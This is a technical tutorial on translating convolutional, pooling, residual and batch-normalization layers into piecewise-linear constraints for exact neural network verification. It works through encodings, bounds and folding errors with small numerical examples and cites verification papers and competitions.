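# Translating convolutional, pooling, residual and normalization layers into piecewise-linear constraints

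## What an exact verification query contains

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it does not. Testing can only sample such a set, so a classifier of handwritten digits can label every test image correctly and still change its answer after changes in pixel values too small to notice. A verifier takes the network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs. In the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it decides whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every real vector x, where f is the function the network computes, P describes the region and Q describes the property.

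Exact verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an x in the region for which Q(f(x)) fails. An exact query is a set of constraints that has a solution if and only if a counterexample exists. A solver therefore refutes the property by finding a solution and proves it by showing that there is none. Specifications in the annual competition of verification tools also describe the counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query it accepts with a proof or a counterexample.

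The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, covers only part of the query. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe a file that constrains the inputs and outputs and leaves the network in a separate file, in the common exchange format ONNX. They defend the separation because it lets people verify the same file they deploy. It also means that the verifier has to turn each layer into constraints, and a mistake there can make a false property look proved. Introductions to the subject mostly show how to do this for the ReLU, the function max(x, 0). For instance, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) centre their survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, on fully connected ReLU networks. Image classifiers also contain convolutions, pooling, normalization and shortcut connections, and each needs its own translation.

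### The network as a graph of constraints

A feed-forward network is a directed acyclic graph of operations that computes outputs from inputs. To build the query, the verifier creates one real variable for each value and one constraint for each operation, relating the operation's output to its inputs. For an affine operation, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the constraint is a linear equation.

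Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, write out a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs between −2 and 2, two ReLUs and one output, and the property is that the output always exceeds −5. With the variables renamed, the query is:

- input region: −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
- first affine layer: p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂
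- ReLUs: r = max(p, 0) and s = max(q, 0)
- output layer: z = −r − s
- negated property: z ≤ −5

Any values for the seven variables that satisfy all of these lines would be a counterexample. None exist, because the network computes −|x₁ + x₂|, which never falls below −4. A solver has to determine that no counterexample exists from the constraints alone.

The input region must be a polyhedron, which is a set defined by linear inequalities, or a union of polyhedra. For images, it usually lets each pixel change by at most some ε, which gives two inequalities per pixel. The negated property often contains an "or". For example, a classifier misjudges an image of a 7 if 0 scores at least as high as 7, or 1 does, and so on through the other labels. A verifier can pose one query per wrong label or keep the "or" in a single query. Bunel and colleagues build the "or" into the network by adding layers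 that reduce the whole property to the sign of one output.

"Exact" means arithmetic on real numbers, while deployed networks run in floating point and round at every step. Many solvers ignore the difference, and Roy and colleagues respond with a number type called real, which lets whoever writes a query explicitly allow this. The difference matters for solutions very close to the boundary of the property. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues reran every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the ONNX software. The input had to lie in the region with no tolerance. If the output broke the property only within a margin of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

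### ReLU as the reference case

Without the two ReLU lines, the toy query would be a linear program, a problem that standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. The ReLU is a piecewise-linear constraint: a relation between variables that becomes linear once one of finitely many cases is chosen. Its cases, or phases, are "inactive" and "active", and the relation y = max(x, 0) is the disjunction

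(x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x).

Both phases allow x = 0, which does no harm, since they agree there that y = 0.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has no "or", only linear constraints in which some variables must take whole values. To express the disjunction in that form, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, assume known bounds l ≤ x ≤ u with l < 0 < u, and add one variable a that may be only 0 or 1:

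- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. The last two lines become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a). If a = 0, the third line gives y ≤ 0. Combined with y ≥ 0, this means y = 0, and y ≥ x then gives x ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes y ≤ x + 2, which holds for every x ≥ −2. If a = 1, the fourth line gives y ≤ x, so y = x, and y ≥ 0 then gives x ≥ 0. The third line becomes y ≤ 3, which already holds because x ≤ 3. Therefore x = 2 allows only a = 1 and y = 2, and x = −1 allows only a = 0 and y = 0.

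This is a big-M encoding, in which a 0/1 variable switches a linear constraint on or off using a constant M, large enough that the constraint has no effect when it is off. Here u and −l serve as M. If the constant is too small, the encoding is wrong. Suppose the query uses u = 1 but x can reach 3. Then y ≤ a caps y at 1, and the query excludes every network input with x between 1 and 3, including any counterexamples among them.

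A reversed inequality causes the same kind of error. In the toy version of this encoding, Bunel and colleagues print y ≤ x instead of y ≥ x, though their general formula is correct. The misprint requires both p and q to be nonnegative, which leaves only inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0. A solver would then report z > −1 as proved, although x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives z = −4.

A constant that is too large keeps the encoding exact but makes it slow, because MILP solvers begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. That produces a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that contains every true input-output pair and possibly some false ones. Eliminating a from the four lines leaves y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and

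y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

a triangle over the interval from l to u. For l = −2 and u = 3, the relaxation allows y up to 1.2 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. With −100 and 100 in place of the real bounds, it allows 50.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of a much milder loosening on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing bounds for later layers. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) still uses the symmetric form to state the standard encoding.

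### Bounds and stable units

The bounds l and u come from the input region. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes an interval for each variable, moving forward through the graph. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight, and the upper bound uses the opposite bounds. If x = 3v₁ − 2v₂, and v₁ and v₂ lie between 0 and 1, then x lies between −2 and 3, which are the bounds in the worked example. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], which is then an input interval for the next layer.

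When u ≤ 0, the ReLU constraint reduces to y = 0. When l ≥ 0, it reduces to y = x. In both cases the unit is stable because the bounds allow only one phase, so its encoding needs no disjunction or 0/1 variable. Otherwise the unit is unstable. If the region in the example shrinks so that v₁ is at least 0.8, the lower bound of x becomes 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, and the unit is stably active.

A query's difficulty depends on the input region and the weights as well as the number of units. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs, one trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case error and the other trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool it. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first classifier had an average of 121 units that the verifier could not show to be stable, and verification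 took a mean of 3.5 seconds. The second had an average of 546 such units and took a mean of 136 seconds.

Interval arithmetic loses precision with depth because it treats the inputs of every operation as independent. In the toy network, p and q both lie between −4 and 4, so r and s lie between 0 and 4, and z comes out between −8 and 0. That is too loose to prove z > −5, but r and s can never both be 4, since q = −p. Linear programming can account for this dependence. The triangle relaxation gives r ≤ (p + 4)/2 and s ≤ (q + 4)/2, and adding the two yields r + s ≤ 4, so z ≥ −4, which proves the property. Linear programs take much longer to solve than intervals take to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programming only for ReLUs whose input could still have either sign, since a tighter bound doesn't help with a unit already known to be stable.

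### Case splits and the solvers that make them

If bounds alone do not decide the query, the solver makes a case split by choosing a piecewise-linear constraint and dividing the query into one subproblem per phase. Suppose it splits on r = max(p, 0) in the toy network. In the active subproblem, p ≥ 0 and r = p. Since q = −p, the other ReLU is now stably inactive, so z = −p ≥ −4, which contradicts z ≤ −5. The inactive subproblem leads to the same contradiction, with the roles of the two ReLUs reversed. Two unstable units have four combinations of phases, but the solver checks only two subproblems because the first split also fixes the phase of the second unit.

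Once the solver has chosen a phase for every unstable unit, the remaining constraints are all linear equations or inequalities, so the subproblem is a linear program. The search must end because k unstable ReLUs produce at most 2ᵏ of these programs, but solving that many can take a long time. Deciding such queries is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on all of them.

Three families of solvers organize the same splits differently. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search over the phases with techniques from logic and leave the linear part to a specialised procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an SMT solver that looks at each step for values satisfying both the linear and the piecewise-linear constraints, and splits when it cannot find them. Some SMT solvers also use clause learning, which records combinations of phases that led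 to a contradiction so that the solver does not try them again. One example is NeuralSAT, listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). MILP verifiers pass the 0/1 variables to a general-purpose optimizer such as Gurobi, which relaxes them and then branches on their values. Branch-and-bound verifiers compute a lower bound on the output for each subproblem. They discard the subproblem if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise split it again, either on a unit or on the range of an input.

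The families overlap. Bunel and colleagues show that the early SMT solvers Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch-and-bound. Marabou can pass a whole query to Gurobi. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound tool that also uses a MILP encoding on smaller networks.

Xu and colleagues point out that all three traditionally use one two-way choice for each unstable ReLU. They claim that the last hidden layer needs only about half as many 0/1 variables. Because max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2, each unit contributes an |x| term to the output. If that term has a positive weight, a solver that minimises the output pushes it down to its true value, so the unit needs no 0/1 variable. They argue that no such reduction exists for the earlier layers, assuming P ≠ NP.

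### Four counts for each layer

We can compare the translations of different layers by counting the variables, linear equations and disjunctions each one adds, and the phases in each disjunction. The numbers of variables and equations determine the size of each linear program, while the numbers of disjunctions and phases determine how many linear programs the solver may have to solve. The variable count includes only the real-valued variables that represent values in the network, not the 0/1 variables that encode disjunctions in a MILP. Equations inside a phase are not counted until the solver has chosen that phase.

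| Operation, per output value | New variables | New linear equations | New disjunctions | Phases per disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Stable ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Unstable ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By this reckoning the toy network adds five variables to its two inputs, with three linear equations and two disjunctions of two phases each.

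## Convolution and average pooling as linear equations

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input and applies the same weights to every patch. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a small array of weights, the kernel, that slides across a grid of values. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the value under it, sums the products and usually adds a bias. After training, the weights and bias are constants, so each output is an affine function of the input and becomes one linear equation in the query.

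### The index formula

An image usually has several channels, which are grids of the same size, such as its red, green and blue values. A filter has one kernel per input channel and adds up their results to make one output channel. Let x[c, i, j] be the input value in channel c, row i and column j, counting from 0. For k×k kernels with weights w and biases β, output channel o is

y[o, i, j] = β[o] + Σ w[o, c, a, b] · x[c, s·i + d·a − p, s·j + d·b − p],

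where the sum runs over all input channels c and over a and b from 0 to k − 1. Any x whose row or column lies outside the image counts as 0. The stride s is the distance between neighbouring positions of the kernel. The padding p is the number of rows and columns of zeros added on each side of the image. The dilation d is the spacing between the input values that neighbouring weights multiply. *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024) notes that even PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, concedes that dilation is "harder to describe". In the formula it just multiplies the kernel index, as the stride multiplies the output index.

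An n×n input gives (n + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1)/s + 1 outputs along each axis, with the fraction rounded down. Away from the padding, the equations for one output channel use the same coefficients on different variables.

### A 3×3 image

Take one channel with pixels x₁ to x₉, numbered row by row, the kernel [[1, 2], [3, −1]], bias 0.5, stride 1 and no padding. The kernel fits in four positions:

- y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₄ − x₅ + 0.5
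- y₂ = x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₅ − x₆ + 0.5
- y₃ = x₄ + 2x₅ + 3x₇ − x₈ + 0.5
- y₄ = x₅ + 2x₆ + 3x₈ − x₉ + 0.5

As a matrix, the layer has 4 rows, 9 columns and 16 nonzero entries:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

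Flipping the kernel would make these equations wrong. In signal processing, convolution rotates the kernel by 180 degrees before sliding it, while deep learning libraries leave it as it is. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two versions are interchangeable when the kernel is learned, since training can learn the rotated weights instead. They are not interchangeable for a verifier, because the kernel's weights are already fixed. The rotated kernel would give y₁ = −x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₄ + x₅ + 0.5. If x₁ = 1 and the other pixels are 0, this makes y₁ equal to −0.5 instead of 1.5, so a ReLU applied to it would be inactive instead of active.

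Padding can cause a different mistake. With p = 1, the example has 16 outputs, and the top-left one is −x₁ + 0.5 because the other three weights multiply padded zeros. Those zeros are constants, so if a translator pads the image first and then lets every cell of the padded image change by ε, the query includes inputs that the network can never receive, and the solver may return a false counterexample.

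A larger stride removes equations. With s = 2 and no padding, only y₁ remains, so x₃, x₆, x₇, x₈ and x₉ no longer appear in any equation. Dilation applies the kernel to inputs that are farther apart. With d = 2 and stride 1, the only output is x₁ + 2x₃ + 3x₇ − x₉ + 0.5.

### What a dense matrix costs

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A convolutional layer of 16 filters with 3×3 kernels and padding 1 turns them into 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 outputs, with one equation for each. Each equation has 27 coefficients in the interior of the image, 18 along an edge and 12 in a corner. Together the equations have 424,128 nonzero coefficients, all copies of 432 weights. A dense matrix for the same layer has 16,384 × 3,072 entries, about 50 million, of which more than 99% are zero, and takes up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

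Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, argues that convolutional layers need no separate treatment because they are linear nodes that share some weights. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, likewise encode each output for a MILP solver as one linear equation with no 0/1 variable. Both encodings preserve the query's solutions, and a linear programming solver that stores only nonzero coefficients loses little efficiency by using them. They become inefficient when a tool stores the zero coefficients or multiplies by them.

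This matters most for verifiers that compute bounds by backward substitution. They express a unit as a weighted sum of values in the previous layer, replace each value with its expression in the layer before that, and continue to the input. For affine layers, the replacement is exact and is a matrix multiplication. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reports that implementations using standard dense multiplication ran out of graphics-card memory on networks of about 170,000 units.

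The tool GPUPoly tracks which earlier values a unit depends on. In one example, a unit depends on a block of 18 of the 50 values one layer back and 32 of the 72 values two layers back. GPUPoly packs only the coefficients for those values into small dense matrices, which graphics cards multiply efficiently. It proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million units in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. GPUPoly isn't a complete verifier because it computes bounds without splitting cases.

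### Average pooling and other affine layers

Average pooling replaces each pooling window, a group of neighbouring values in one channel, with their mean. If the window covers all four outputs of the 3×3 example, the equation is

m = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/4.

Average pooling over a k × k window is a convolution whose weights are 1/k² within a channel and 0 between channels. The mean is linear, so each window adds one variable and one equation, and no disjunction. Dumoulin and Visin loosely describe all pooling as applying a non-linearity, which is true of max pooling but not of average pooling.

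Software differs in whether the divisor in average pooling counts padding zeros. If a 2×2 window at the border covers one real value, 8, and three padding zeros, the mean is 2 if the zeros are counted and 8 if they are not. The translator has to read this setting from the network file.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also use averaging outside the network. They test whether a classifier's predicted class changes when an image shrinks, and model the shrinking as an extra layer that averages square neighbourhoods of pixels. This layer is linear for a fixed scale factor, and their encoding uses 0/1 variables to select among the possible factors.

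Global average pooling uses the whole channel as its window. After the 16-filter layer above, it would produce 16 values, each given by a linear equation in which all 1,024 inputs have the coefficient 1/1,024.

Flattening turns the grid of values into a list for a fully connected layer. It does no arithmetic, so a translator can reuse the existing variables and add no equations. The list must be in the same order as in the original network, or the next layer's weights will multiply the wrong variables. Two channels a and b flatten to a₁, a₂, …, b₁, b₂, … if the software goes through one channel at a time, and to a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, … if it goes through one pixel at a time. A query with the wrong order still looks well formed, so a translator should check the translation against the original network on a few inputs.

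Transposed convolution, common in networks that produce images, multiplies by the transpose of a convolution's matrix. With the kernel above and no bias, it maps four inputs, u₁ through u₄, to nine outputs. The columns of the table give the coefficients, so the first output is z₁ = u₁ and the middle one is z₅ = −u₁ + 3u₂ + 2u₃ + u₄. Dumoulin and Visin warn against the name "deconvolution" because the operation restores the shape of the original input but not its values. With a stride above 1, even the shape is ambiguous. For example, a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and padding 1 turns both a 5×5 and a 6×6 input into a 3×3 output, so the transposed layer needs an extra setting to fix its output size.

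### How affine layers change the bounds

None of these layers adds a case of its own, but they can affect how many ReLUs after them are stable. Suppose each pixel in the 3×3 example lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts each of y₁ to y₄ between −0.5 and 6.5, and these bounds are exact. Averaging the four intervals gives the same range for m. Substituting the four equations into the mean gives a different answer:

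m = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.5x₃ + x₄ + 1.25x₅ + 0.25x₆ + 0.75x₇ + 0.5x₈ − 0.25x₉ + 0.5

The true range is therefore 0.25 to 5.75. The interval bound is too low because the outputs share pixels. The output y₁ reaches −0.5 only when x₅ = 1, which raises y₂ by 3. A ReLU applied to m is unstable under the interval bounds but stably active under the exact ones, so the substitution removes a disjunction.

LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut in Luna, their program for computing bounds. Luna skips backward substitution for a unit when all earlier layers are affine, on the grounds that interval bounds are then exact. In general, they are exact only for the first affine layer, as m shows. The shortcut is still safe, but it can leave a ReLU classed as unstable when backward substitution would have shown it to be stable.

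Global average pooling shrinks the range of a value by a factor of 1,024 if it is the only one of the 1,024 values in a channel that can vary, but if all their intervals have the same width, the interval for the mean is just as wide. Transposed convolution can widen the bounds of neighbouring outputs unequally. When every u is between 0 and 1, z₁ stays in that range while z₅ runs from −1 to 6. Flattening leaves each bound unchanged.

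Backward substitution through a convolution multiplies a row of coefficients by the convolution's matrix. This is the same calculation that training uses to pass gradients back through the layer, and deep learning libraries do it efficiently as a transposed convolution, without writing out the matrix. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts the running time of a whole backward bound computation close to that of an ordinary gradient pass.

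### CNN-ABS: cutting a convolutional network down

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz write in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) that most tools at the time still verified convolutional networks by first converting them to fully connected ones. Their tool, CNN-ABS, used the small windows of convolution and pooling to shrink the query before passing it to a solver.

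CNN-ABS picks the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it, and computes bounds for the units there. It then cuts the connections into that layer, treats its units as inputs that can take any value within their bounds, and deletes every earlier unit that no longer has a path to the output. The smaller network can produce every output that the original can, and possibly others, so if it has no counterexample, the original has none either.

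If the solver finds a counterexample, CNN-ABS runs the original network on the counterexample's values for the real input. If the original network does not violate the property there, the counterexample is spurious, and CNN-ABS restores some of the cut units and tries again. In the worst case it restores the whole original network, so the procedure is complete if the solver is. Ostrovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a network that always outputs 0, whose abstract version can output up to 2. The abstract version is enough to prove that the output never reaches 5, but checking whether the output can reach 1 produces a spurious counterexample.

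Restoring one unit reconnects only the earlier units that feed into it. In the 3×3 example, restoring y₁ alone would reconnect four of the nine pixels. In a fully connected layer, restoring any unit usually reconnects all the units before it.

Ostrovsky and colleagues tested the method on three digit classifiers of 2,719 to 4,636 units, with Marabou as the solver. They used 100 images per network and let each pixel change by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, which made 900 queries with a limit of one hour each. Each query asked whether the runner-up label could overtake the correct one. CNN-ABS solved 573 queries and Marabou alone solved 506. On those that both solved, CNN-ABS took 15.7% less time on average, with a median saving of 24.6%. Its 573 answers came at these stages:

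| Answer | Bounds alone | Whole layer cut | Some units restored | Original network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 | 526 |
| Counterexample | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 | 47 |

Gradual refinement contributed very little, since only 22 queries ended with the layer partly restored. The order of restoration hardly mattered. In a separate test on 100 images, the method solved 75 to 77 queries with five ways of ranking the units by importance, and 73 with a random order. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow refinement is ineffective and that the method mainly helps when the property is true. Some of the gain may also come from a new bound for max-pooling that they built into CNN-ABS, since they did not test the abstraction without that bound. The method solved few of the harder queries. On the network with three convolutional layers and a pixel change of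 0.03, it solved 5 of 100, while Marabou alone solved 1.

### Convolutions in current verifiers

Current tools mostly keep convolution as a distinct operation. α,β-CROWN relies on the auto_LiRPA library, which supports convolution and average pooling and runs on graphics cards, according to its developers' description quoted by Ladner and colleagues. Luna gives each convolution its own node in the graph and substitutes through it exactly. LeCates and Wu's list of supported operations includes convolution but no pooling, so a user with an average-pooling layer would have to rewrite it as a convolution with constant weights.

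LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees hold only up to rounding error. GPUPoly computes everything in interval arithmetic, so its bounds cover every rounding mode and every order in which the hardware might add the products. Müller and colleagues had to write their own interval matrix routines because existing libraries do not provide them.

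## Folding batch normalization into neighbouring layers

In image classifiers, a convolution often feeds a batch normalization layer. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) describes such layers as almost mandatory in modern architectures. After training, the layer multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another, so it is affine and adds no cases to the search. A translator can often remove it by folding, which means changing the weights and bias of an adjacent affine layer so that it computes the combined result of both layers.

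### Training and inference

During training, batch normalization computes each channel's mean and variance over all positions in all images of the batch. It subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The result for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the network isn't yet a function of a single input.

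At inference, when people use the trained network, the layer replaces the batch statistics with a stored mean μ and a stored variance σ², usually running averages from training. It computes

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the size of a pixel change. Everything on the right except x is now a constant. Tjeng and colleagues therefore treat batch normalization as linear at evaluation time. They do the same for dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training and does nothing afterwards.

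The translator should check which mode the network file specifies. The ONNX batch normalization operator also has a training mode, in which the layer computes the mean and variance from its current input. In a query about one image, both would depend on that image alone, so the layer would no longer be affine.

### The folded weights and bias

The inference map has the form y = αx + δ, with

α = γ/√(σ² + ε) and δ = β − αμ.

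Suppose x comes from a convolution with kernel weights w and bias b, so that x = Σ w·v + b, where the sum runs over the input values v under the kernel. Substituting this into the map gives

y = Σ (αw)·v + α(b − μ) + β.

This is another convolution, with weights αw and bias α(b − μ) + β. Each output channel has its own γ, β, μ and σ², so the translator scales each filter by a different α.

Suppose one channel has γ = 3, β = 1, μ = 2 and √(σ² + ε) = 2, and follows a convolution with kernel (1, −1) and bias 0.5. Then α = 1.5 and δ = −2, so the folded kernel is (1.5, −1.5) and the folded bias is 1.5 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.25. For the input values 4 and 1, the original convolution gives 3.5, which batch normalization turns into 3 × 1.5/2 + 1 = 3.25. The folded convolution gives 6 − 1.5 − 1.25 = 3.25 in one step.

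Without folding, the query needs one more variable and one more equation, such as y = 1.5x − 2, for every value in the layer. The layer of 16 filters on a 32×32 colour image would need 16,384 of each. Folding avoids them by changing 432 weights and 16 biases. It doesn't tighten interval bounds, since interval arithmetic is already exact for a map of a single variable, so the same ReLUs are stable with or without folding.

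Network files store the variance, not the standard deviation, so a translator that omits the square root gets the wrong constants. In the example, it would divide by about 4 instead of 2 and halve α. Misplacing ε can also make α wrong. Yvinec and colleagues print the denominator as σ + ε instead of √(σ² + ε). The two are almost equal when σ is 2, but when σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the correct denominator is about 0.033 and the printed one is 0.011, which makes α about three times too large.

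A negative γ reverses the bounds. With γ = −3 in the example, the map becomes y = −1.5x + 4, and x between 0 and 4 gives y between −2 and 4. If the translator leaves the layer unfolded and computes y's lower bound from x's lower bound and y's upper bound from x's upper bound, it requires y to be at least 4 and at most −2. No value satisfies both constraints, so the solver would report every property as proved.

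### Before a convolution, after a ReLU and after an addition

When batch normalization comes before a convolution, the translator can fold it forward. The convolution then computes

Σ w·(αx + δ) + b = Σ (αw)·x + b + δ·Σ w.

With several input channels, each has its own α and δ, and the new bias sums their contributions. If the channel in the example feeds a convolution with kernel (2, 1) and no bias, the folded kernel is (3, 1.5) and the folded bias is −2 × 3 = −6. The forward formula of Yvinec and colleagues multiplies β by the weights but not the μ term, so it would give a bias of 0 here.

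If a ReLU separates the convolution from the batch normalization after it, folding backward is impossible in general. In the example, y = 1.5·max(x, 0) − 2 can be as low as −2, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, whatever the weights before it. The translator can still fold forward into the next convolution or fully connected layer. If another ReLU comes next instead, the batch normalization keeps its own equations. These make the query larger but add no disjunctions.

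Batch normalization can be folded across average pooling, because the mean of αx + δ over a window is α times the mean of x, plus δ. This identity fails at the border if the software counts padding zeros in the mean. Yvinec and colleagues fold through pooling layers of any kind, but for max-pooling that is correct only if γ is not negative. For example, if α = −1, δ = 0 and the window contains 1 and 3, taking the maximum and then scaling gives −3, while scaling first gives −1.

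Batch normalization can also follow an addition, as in some residual networks. If its input is u + v, its output is αu + αv + δ. The translator can fold the normalization into the two layers that produce u and v by scaling both and adding the shift to only one. The algorithm of Yvinec and colleagues applies the full backward formula, including the shift, to every layer that feeds the normalization. This works when the graph concatenates the layers' outputs, but when it adds them, the shift is included twice. With α = 1.5, δ = −2, u = 2 and v = 4, the correct output is 1.5 × 6 − 2 = 7, but the algorithm gives 1.5 × 6 − 2 − 2 = 5.

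### The error at a padded border

Folding batch normalization forward into a convolution gives wrong results at the border if the convolution pads its input with zeros. The original network adds these zeros after batch normalization, so they stay 0. The folded network adds them before the merged normalization, so each zero has the same effect as a padding value of δ in the original network.

Consider a row of three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, in the example channel. Batch normalization turns each into 1.5x − 2, and a convolution with kernel (1, 2, 1), no bias and one padding zero on each side follows. The original network computes:

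- z₁ = 3x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 6
- z₂ = 1.5x₁ + 3x₂ + 1.5x₃ − 8
- z₃ = 1.5x₂ + 3x₃ − 6

The forward formula gives the kernel (1.5, 3, 1.5) and the bias −2 × 4 = −8 for all three outputs. This bias is correct for the middle output but too low by 2 for the outer two, because it includes δ times the weight on the padding zero. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the true z₁ is 1.5 and the folded one is −0.5, so a ReLU after it would be inactive instead of active. With a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 image, the error can affect the 124 border positions out of 1,024 in each output channel.

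A translator can fix this by giving each position its own bias, here −6, −8 and −6. This adds no equations to an exact query, which already has a separate one for each output, but an ordinary convolutional layer stores only one bias per channel. The translator can instead pad with the value that batch normalization maps to 0, which is −δ/α, or 4/3 in the example. No such value exists if γ = 0. It can also leave the batch normalization unfolded.

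### When folding is possible

The usual procedure folds a batch normalization layer only if it is in a simple chain with the convolution or fully connected layer that will absorb it. Yvinec and colleagues give a condition that applies to any feed-forward graph. They start at the batch normalization layer and follow the connections through operations such as addition, concatenation and flattening, stopping at any layer with weights or any activation function. On the input side, the search also covers other layers that read the same values. The batch normalization layer can be folded if and only if at least one side, input or output, contains some other layer and ends only at layers with weights.

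This condition is needed because a fold changes a value that several layers may use. Suppose the sum s = u + v feeds both the batch normalization and a layer that computes 3s + 1. Folding into the layers before the addition replaces s with s′ = 1.5s − 2, so the other layer must compute 2s′ + 5 to get the same result. For s = 6, s′ is 7 and both expressions equal 19. A layer with weights can make this correction as long as γ is not 0. A ReLU has no weights to adjust, so if one takes s as input, the translator can't fold into the layers before the addition.

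Yvinec and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient by giving an algorithm that does the folding, and they measured how much running time it saves. On a small test network with a skip connection, the usual procedure folded nothing, while theirs cut the running time by 48%. On a 56-layer residual network for small colour images, the usual procedure saved 43% and theirs saved 51%. The two procedures did equally well on the standard ResNet-50.

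The theorem needs two qualifications when used as a rule for queries. It does not account for zero padding, so a forward fold that it allows can still be wrong at the border. It also depends only on the network's layout, not on particular parameter values. For instance, a batch normalization between two ReLUs does fold if α is positive and δ is 0, because α·max(x, 0) = max(αx, 0).

DNNV is a tool that rewrites networks into forms other verifiers accept. According to DNNV's *DNN Simplification*, the tool folds batch normalization into a preceding convolution or fully connected layer if it can, and otherwise turns it into a separate convolution. In the example this would be a 1×1 kernel with weight 1.5 and bias −2. With several channels, the kernel is diagonal, meaning that each output channel uses only the matching input channel. A later pass merges such a convolution into the next one, but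 only if neither uses zero padding. This restriction avoids the border error but leaves some extra variables and equations.

### Rounding in the folded and the original network

The folded and original networks compute the same function over the real numbers but round at different points. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and a layer multiplies its input by 1, divides by a standard deviation of 3 and adds β = −1. For the input 3, the original network computes 3/3 − 1 = 0. Folding stores the weight 1/3 as 0.333, so the folded network computes 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. For this input, the folded network violates a property that requires a nonnegative output, even though the original network satisfies it.

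In 32-bit arithmetic the differences are much smaller. When Yvinec and colleagues folded their test networks, vectors of 1,000 outputs changed by at most about 10⁻⁶ in total. But they measured this on ordinary inputs, while a verifier looks for the worst input in a region. The mismatch can also go the other way. People fold networks to make them run faster, so the deployed network may be folded while the verifier has the original.

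Even a verifier that reads the deployed file can't determine the computer's exact output, because formats such as ONNX omit details that affect rounding (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Software may add the products of a convolution in different orders, and the order can change the result because floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

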